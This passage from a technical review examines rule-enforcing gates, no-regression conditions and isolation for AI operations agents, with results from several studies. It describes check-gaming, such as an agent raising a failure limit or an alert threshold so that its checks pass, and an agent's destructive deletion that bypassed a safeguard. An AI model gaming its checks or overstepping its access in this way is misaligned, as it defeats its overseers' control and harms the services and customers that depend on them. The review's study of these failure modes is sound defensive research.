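The person who judges a specification may be relying on the same model that has to obey it. Tiffany and colleagues, for example, used the same model to write the policy and carry out the task in each of their tests. They acknowledge that this may seem circular, but argue that the policy writer has a narrower job and never reads untrusted text, so an attacker can't reach it and it has fewer chances to drift from the task.

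This works well against attacks, but less well against shared blind spots. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that deleting a certain service will leave its storage intact. It permits the deletion as policy writer and carries it out as agent. Both steps rest on the same mistake, even though they look like independent agreement. Mughal and Bilal make a similar point about having one model write several versions of a program and trusting the answer on which the versions agree. They rank this as weaker evidence than agreement with an independently developed program, though their ranking is based on a conceptual argument, not a measurement.

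An agent that can edit its own rules can also pass a check by loosening the rule. Suppose a rollout must stop if more than 1% of requests fail. The new version fails 3% of them, so the agent raises the limit to 5%, explaining that the old one was "too sensitive", and every later check passes. Such an edit can look like ordinary work, because limits do sometimes need adjusting.

The simplest remedy is to make the important rules read-only. Shi and colleagues let a company write general policies that apply to every task, and no model-written policy can permit anything those policies forbid. The model in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) may revise only the detailed rules that implement a fixed safety requirement. The design enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model's honesty. There is also some evidence that people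 who know the system write better rules than models do. On a second set of attacks, Shi and colleagues' model-written policies let 3.9% succeed, while hand-written policies let none succeed. But a mistake in a read-only rule stays until a person corrects it, which may be too late during an outage.

Another option is to have a different model or a person write the tests, as Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to do, so that the tests and the code are less likely to share an error. There is little evidence so far that using a different model helps. Shi and colleagues had several models write policies for a GPT-4o agent, and attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with each. GPT-4o did about as well as the best of them when it wrote policies for itself. However, the attacks came from outsiders, so the experiment doesn't test whether a writer and an agent share false beliefs.

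Deliberately changing the rules can reveal weak ones. An engineer could change the replica rule from "at least three" to "at least two" and run the gate's tests. If they all still pass, they wouldn't catch an agent making the same change. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes a related check for AI-written software, in which a program adds bugs and confirms that the proof of correctness then fails. Hickey would also require an example showing that a rule's conditions can be true. A gate rule that applies only if `env == "prod"` never takes effect if the company's label is `production`, and its empty log could be mistaken for compliance.

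Hickey's design is mostly untested, but Fonseca and colleagues' negative testing and Wu's discovery of the empty checks both support the idea.

Human audit has the clearest measured benefit. In Shi and colleagues' main test, it reduced successful attacks from 1.0% to zero. However, Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that frequent requests for confirmation tire people and lead them to grant too many permissions. Hickey proposes showing reviewers only changes to the specification, not the code, and estimates that this would cut their reading by more than 90%, but has not yet measured it.

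Reviewers also need to read the rule, not just the model's explanation of it. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample policies, emails may go only to users on a particular list according to the explanation, but the rule allows any address at the company.

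## Tests of operations agents under rules and under no-regression conditions

A company can test its rules by running an agent behind the gate that enforces them and recording what the gate stops and what still goes wrong. Researchers published several such tests in 2025 and 2026. Most count refusals or successful repairs, and only a few look for harm that no rule covered.

### A gate that refused one action in 78

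Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, describe a gate for agents that repair slow services on Kubernetes. A planner, which can be a fixed program or a language model, reads a summary of the problem and must answer with one of four actions:

- add one more copy of a program
- raise a program's processor allowance by up to 0.1 cores
- evict one pod from its node
- return a program to its earlier version

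The gate checks the answer against these limits and a list of protected targets. Just before the action runs, it also checks quotas, disruption budgets and the number of repairs in progress.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia passed 78 recorded answers from three Claude models through the gate. It allowed 77 and rejected one, which would have added three copies when the limit was one. It also rejected all 11 inputs they wrote to get past it, such as a request to delete a namespace or to add 99 copies.

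A refusal rate of 1 in 78 can mean very different things. Let $h$ be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful actions that the gate catches, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it refuses by mistake. The refusal rate is then

$$r = hc + (1-h)f$$

Even if the gate never refuses a harmless action, a refusal rate of 1.3% could mean that 1.3% of the actions were harmful and the gate caught them all, or that 26% were harmful and it caught one in twenty. The models' prompt also listed the four permitted actions, so it isn't surprising that few answers broke the rules. The one action the gate refused, adding three extra copies, might have been a reasonable repair. Nobody carried out the 78 actions, so there are no outcomes to compare with the gate's decisions.

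An action can satisfy the gate and still be the wrong repair. Habibi and Leon-Garcia also constructed a problem in which a program was slow because another program on the same machine was using up the processor. ARBITER's fixed planner selected a slight increase in the slow program's allowance, which the rules permitted but which would have left the other program in place. The models selected moving the slow program to another machine, which the rules also permitted.

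In separate live tests, the gate didn't interfere with useful repairs. The fixed planner rolled back a faulty release in all ten runs, after about 80 seconds on average. But the researchers had chosen faults that one of the four actions could fix, so the tests provide little evidence of how often such a short list would block the right repair.

Deliberately causing harm is a better way to estimate $c$. *Nidus* (2026) reports such a test on a gate that protects a software project's records, such as its requirements, components and the connectors between them. The researchers tried to remove each of 49 elements in turn, and the gate rejected 32 of the removals (65%). It protected every component but none of the five connectors, and the researchers then added a rule for connectors. It also failed to protect any of its own ten rules, because the test copy lacked a setting that the real system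 has. Such a test measures only the kinds of damage that the testers thought to try.

### Two scenarios chosen by the gate's designers

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate with access to more data. The agent submits a request stating its goal, and a policy program compares the request with current records of the company's AWS resources, their dependencies and their traffic. If the program approves the request, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved action on that resource.

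He and Yu simulated two mistakes. In one, an agent tried to shut down a server it believed was unused, although other programs depended on it. In the other, an agent tried to shrink a cluster during peak traffic. The gate refused both requests. A gate that read only the command text could not have distinguished either request from routine housekeeping. The extra data therefore moved these outages from the "not expressible" class to the class that a rule can stop.

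The tests don't show how many other outages the gate would stop. He and Yu built the gate and chose both scenarios, so they could write policies to fit those scenarios. They don't report how many trials they ran for these scenarios or how many harmless requests the gate refused. A gate that refused everything would have passed. They acknowledge that their hand-written policies "require explicit human foresight".

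### Harm from permitted actions

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures harm to users separately from rule-breaking. In each main run, an agent manages a working demonstration application, such as an online shop, for a nominal 90 minutes. A program injects about 60 faults during the first hour. The agent starts work every two minutes, reads the alerts, and can restart, scale, roll back or patch services.

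The rules forbid three operations outright: reading secrets, deleting a namespace and editing the benchmark's own rules. The risk score also counts actions on services outside the incident's scope, meaning the services that the fault could affect:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{n_{\text{out}} + n_{\text{forb}}}{n_{\text{exec}} + n_{\text{forb}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{exec}}$ is the number of actions the agent carries out, $n_{\text{out}}$ the number of those actions that fall outside the scope, and $n_{\text{forb}}$ the number of times it attempts a forbidden operation. If an agent carries out ten actions, two of them outside the scope, and attempts one forbidden operation, its risk is $3/11$, or 27%. A single forbidden attempt also halves the run's overall score, even if the gate blocks it.

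Tian and colleagues measure harm to users by estimating how many requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, then dividing by the number in a run with the same faults and no agent. A result above 100% means users would have been better off without the agent.

No agent attempted a forbidden operation. Yet in seven of the 19 configurations tested, users were worse off on average than with no agent. The table shows a selection:

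| Method and model | Risk | Degraded requests, compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 1.5% | 150.5% |
| COCA, Kimi K2.5 | 5.1% | 132.3% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 103.1% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 100.8% |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | No actions | 92.8% |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 86.9% |
| OpsMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 77.4% |

The risk score was a poor guide to harm. RAG, which gives the model selected logs and traces and asks for one plan each time, had almost the lowest risk score but the worst effect on users. With Kimi, 47% of its 68 actions did not touch any service that was faulty at the time. The scope includes every service that a fault might affect, so an action can miss the faulty one and still be within scope. The agents also often chose the wrong remedy for the right service, which no rule in the benchmark prohibited.

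These figures are noisy, however. Each is an average of three runs, one for each application. ORBIT never acted, so it should have scored 100%, but it scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. The results for Claude Code and ReAct are thus too close to 100% to show harm, but RAG's 150.5% is harder to attribute to noise. Tian and colleagues also used fairly cheap models and a much heavier load than normal, with about six faults active at a time. No configuration repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. In shorter runs with only five faults, ReAct repaired half of them.

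*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a different kind of harm, in the state an agent leaves behind. It gave 12 tasks, such as repairing a storage array, to 18 combinations of agent and model, with three attempts at each task. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would survive events such as a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. Some checks also tested whether existing data was intact or a neighboring machine was still reachable.

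An AI judge reviewed candidate actions from the agents' 16,511 recorded commands, and the audit flagged only 27 commands (0.16% of the total) as risky. The unfinished work was much more common than commands that looked dangerous, partly because an omission, such as failing to save a setting permanently, involves no command that a gate could reject. The three percentages come from different mixtures of tasks, so they don't track the same repairs over time.

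### A condition that lists no hazards

A *no-regression condition* avoids the need to name each kind of damage. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, give the best-developed version for operations agents, which they call Transactional No-Regression. STRATUS is a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults on Kubernetes. It gives each state $s$ of the system a severity score:

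$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

$|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises about speed or availability), and $|L|$ is the number of unhealthy nodes. Somebody has to choose the weights, which are positive numbers. With invented weights of 1, 2 and 4, a system with four alerts, two violations and one unhealthy node has a severity of $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

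Each attempted repair is a *transaction*, a group of commands that STRATUS either keeps or reverses as a whole:

1. Record the current state, a step known as a checkpoint.
2. Run the planned commands, up to a limit of 20.
3. Measure the severity again.
4. If the system hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, commit, which means keeping the changes. Otherwise, undo everything and return to the recorded state.

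Chen, Pan and colleagues illustrate this with several repairs. In one, the agent takes a troubled node out of use, moves its pods elsewhere and adjusts the number of replicas. The severity starts at 12, rises to 18 while the pods are moving, and ends at 9. Applying the no-regression condition after every command would have stopped the repair at 18. STRATUS compares only the start with the end, so it keeps the repair.

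In one failed attempt, the agent shuts down all copies of a program, changes its version and starts three copies of the new version, which is faulty. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because 30 is higher than 15, STRATUS undoes the commands and the severity returns to 15. STRATUS doesn't need a rule that describes what makes a version faulty. The same method would probably catch the checkout release that rejects every payment, which the replica rule allows, if failed payments raise an alert.

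It also allows partial repairs, such as going from one running copy of checkout to two, which a strict replica rule would block.

### The lemma and its assumptions

Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that if the severity is $b$ when STRATUS first detects the failure, then $\mu(s) \le b$ in every state between transactions. They make three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
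- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- No transaction exceeds the maximum number of commands.

The proof is by induction, like the earlier one for gates. A transaction that commits leaves the severity no higher than before, and one that fails returns the system to its earlier state. Read-only agents change nothing. The proof doesn't need the limit on commands, but the limit shortens the time during which severity can be higher.

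An ordinary gate's guarantee depends on correctly predicting what an action will do. STRATUS measures the result instead, so it can catch effects nobody predicted, but it needs a reliable way to reverse them.

The lemma also assumes that the system changes only when an agent acts. A disk can fail between two transactions and push the severity above $b$. If a repair lowers the severity by three points but a node failure during the repair adds four, STRATUS will undo the repair. A harmful change can survive if an unrelated problem clears up at the same time. If the whole system is down at the start, $b$ is infinite, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

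Customers can experience states that the lemma leaves out. Chen, Pan and colleagues call the states inside a transaction hidden, but they mean hidden from the other agents. In the failed repair above, the program had no running copies for a while, and undoing the commands can't bring back orders that customers abandoned in the meantime.

### Evidence that undo helps

Chen, Pan and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two sets of simulated failures. It solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, compared with six for the next-best agent. In ITBench it solved nine of 18, or 50%, while the comparison agent had a success rate of 9.2%. They then removed parts of the design to see which mattered:

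| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 solved | 9 solved |
| Retries without undoing failed repairs | 3 solved | 9 solved |
| One attempt only | 2 solved | 2 solved |

Undo made a large difference on AIOpsLab, probably because failed repairs otherwise left the system harder to fix. It made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 ITBench problems, restarting the affected pods cleared the alerts because the simulated fault did not survive a restart, so STRATUS could succeed without riskier changes. Chen, Pan and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults such as a wrong configuration.

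Both comparisons count solved problems but don't report how often a repair made things worse or by how much, so they are more direct evidence that undo helps with repair than that it protects against harm. STRATUS was also slow, averaging about 13 and a half minutes on AIOpsLab, compared with under four minutes for the next-best agent. It retried at least five times in over 30% of the problems. On a live service, each failed attempt could expose customers to another temporary rise in severity. A rule that paged an engineer after two failed repairs would limit that exposure, but would probably also have stopped some of the successful runs.

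The success rates are out of date, since newer models do better. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested STRATUS and two coding agents with 2026 models on 90 problems, including faults in hardware and operating systems. The agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures, depending on the agent and model. An agent passes the repair check only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy, so a failed check doesn't show whether the agent achieved nothing or caused new damage.

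### What the severity score leaves out

A no-regression condition can catch harm from any cause, but only if the harm affects something the score counts. If STRATUS had handled Samaddar's demonstration and chosen the quick repair that opened the database to traffic from any Azure service, the alert would have cleared and the severity would have fallen, so STRATUS would have committed the change. Deleting old backups would not raise the severity score either.

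Alerts can miss faults even in what they measure, if the faults stay below the alert thresholds. SRE-Marathon has 44 alert rules, and the most sensitive one for failed requests fires only when more than 10% of requests on a particular route fail. A repair that made 8% of payments fail would not trigger it. In a pilot test by Tian and colleagues, one fault stayed below every threshold and raised no alert.

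Using several kinds of measurement helps catch faults that one kind misses. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. All its pods appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS kept working until it found the cause. Somebody has to choose the test requests, though, and if none of them makes a payment, a broken payment page can go unnoticed.

The agent must also be unable to change the score directly. Otherwise, it could raise an alert's threshold, which would lower $|A|$ and satisfy the condition without repairing anything. SRE-Marathon's ban on editing the benchmark's rules addresses a similar problem, and a no-regression condition also needs a hand-written ban of this kind.

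### Actions that nobody can undo

STRATUS reverses changes by recording the declared state of each Kubernetes resource and restoring it. This works well for a version number or a count of copies. But it can't recall an email, refund a payment or recover data that a faulty program has overwritten. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for effects outside the system.

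For this reason, STRATUS permits only actions that it can undo. It can sometimes make a permanent action reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions similarly leaves time to reverse them. In the PocketOS incident, the agent's request bypassed that delay. A severity score would have risen immediately, but too late to help, because the deleted volume also held the backups.

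Somebody therefore has to list which actions are reversible and how to reverse them. STRATUS also has hand-written bans on deleting namespaces, opening interactive sessions and combining several commands in one line. Chen, Pan and colleagues say these rules may not catch every destructive action. A list of reversible actions is still probably easier to complete than a list of hazards, because an engineer can work through the available commands one at a time. It also fails more safely, since any action missing from the list is forbidden. But this means STRATUS may have to refuse the only effective repair.

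### Harm that arrives after the commit

A measurement taken just after a repair can miss damage that develops slowly. Many of SRE-Marathon's alerts fire only after a problem has lasted a minute, and some fire only after five minutes. If STRATUS measured severity with alerts like these as soon as the last command finished, it could commit a harmful change before any alert fired.

Waiting a few minutes would fix this, but some harm occurs only after a later event. In one SREGym problem, a metastable failure, an application gives up on an internal request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests per second, it fails only when a brief shortage of processor time sets off a storm of retries. If an agent had introduced those settings during a repair, the severity at the commit could have been zero. The lower pass rate for durability in InfraBench points to the same weakness,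 since a repair can work when the agent finishes but be lost at the next restart.

A longer observation period would catch more of these cases. But STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time, so a long wait would delay other repairs. It would also make changes harder to undo, because customers keep placing orders during the wait, and restoring an old state could erase those orders.

### Requiring everything else to stay the same

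Relational network verification, a 2024 approach to checking network changes, uses a stricter condition than a severity score. An engineer specifies the intended change, and a program checks that everything else stays the same. If $T$ is the set of traffic that the change should affect, and $p(x)$ is the path that traffic $x$ takes, the second part of the check is roughly

$$p_{\text{after}}(x) = p_{\text{before}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \notin T$$

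Suppose an agent should move checkout's traffic from one link to another, and the engineer describes only that move. If the agent also reroutes payroll traffic, its change fails the check, even though nobody wrote a rule about payroll and no alert has fired. With ordinary invariants, the engineer would have to list every path that should not change.

For Samaddar's web app, the intended change would be to let the app reach its database. A change that also opened the database to other Azure traffic would fail the check, even if no rule banned public exposure. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal that an agent hold every unmentioned attribute constant.

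The approach suits networks because a program can often calculate from the configuration where traffic will go. It's much harder to say what should stay the same in a live shop, where stock levels, orders and load change every second. The approach also requires somebody to know the intended change in advance. An agent still looking for the cause of an outage may not know it, and if the agent writes the description of the intended change itself, it can include a harmful side effect.

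### When isolation prevents the damage

A system can also limit damage by denying the agent access to services it isn't working on. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated network of about 25 machines that already carried the services of many customers, or *tenants*. The agents had to add or change one tenant's service without disturbing the others.

Bracciale and colleagues tested agents with four kinds of access. Some had an unrestricted command line. Others had a limited set of configuration commands, with or without a blocklist of destructive commands. The rest could only submit structured requests, which a separate program carried out, checked and reversed if necessary. After each run, the researchers tested whether every existing service still worked.

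The type of access strongly affected success. In a task with five changes to a tenant's network, the agent with the unrestricted command line failed in all six runs, while the one with structured requests succeeded in all six. But no agent damaged another tenant's service in any run, even when the researchers added network faults, so the blocklist made no difference to safety.

Bracciale and colleagues credit the network's isolation, which keeps each tenant's routes in a separate table so that a mistake in one table does not affect the others. They also observed that agents tended to give up when stuck, which may have helped. They did not run the same tasks without isolation, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

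The runs were also too few to rule out rare damage. By the *rule of three*, if no damage occurs in $n$ runs, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$. The largest groups had 20 runs each, so the limit is about 15%. Showing that the probability is below 1% takes about 300 runs without damage. Showing that it meets Bracciale and colleagues' target for real networks, about one in 100,000, would take about 300,000.

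Isolation has an advantage over a list of hazards because one boundary can stop many kinds of mistake, including ones nobody has imagined. In the PocketOS incident, a token that could manage only web domains would have prevented the deletion however the agent phrased its request. But isolation can't protect the service the agent has to repair, because the agent needs access to it. It also doesn't protect anything that tenants share. Bracciale and colleagues describe a device with one shared set of rules, where a careless reset would affect every tenant. In outages triggered by operations in Google's cluster networks, isolating the clusters from one another helped, or would have helped, far less often than the minimum-capacity rule.
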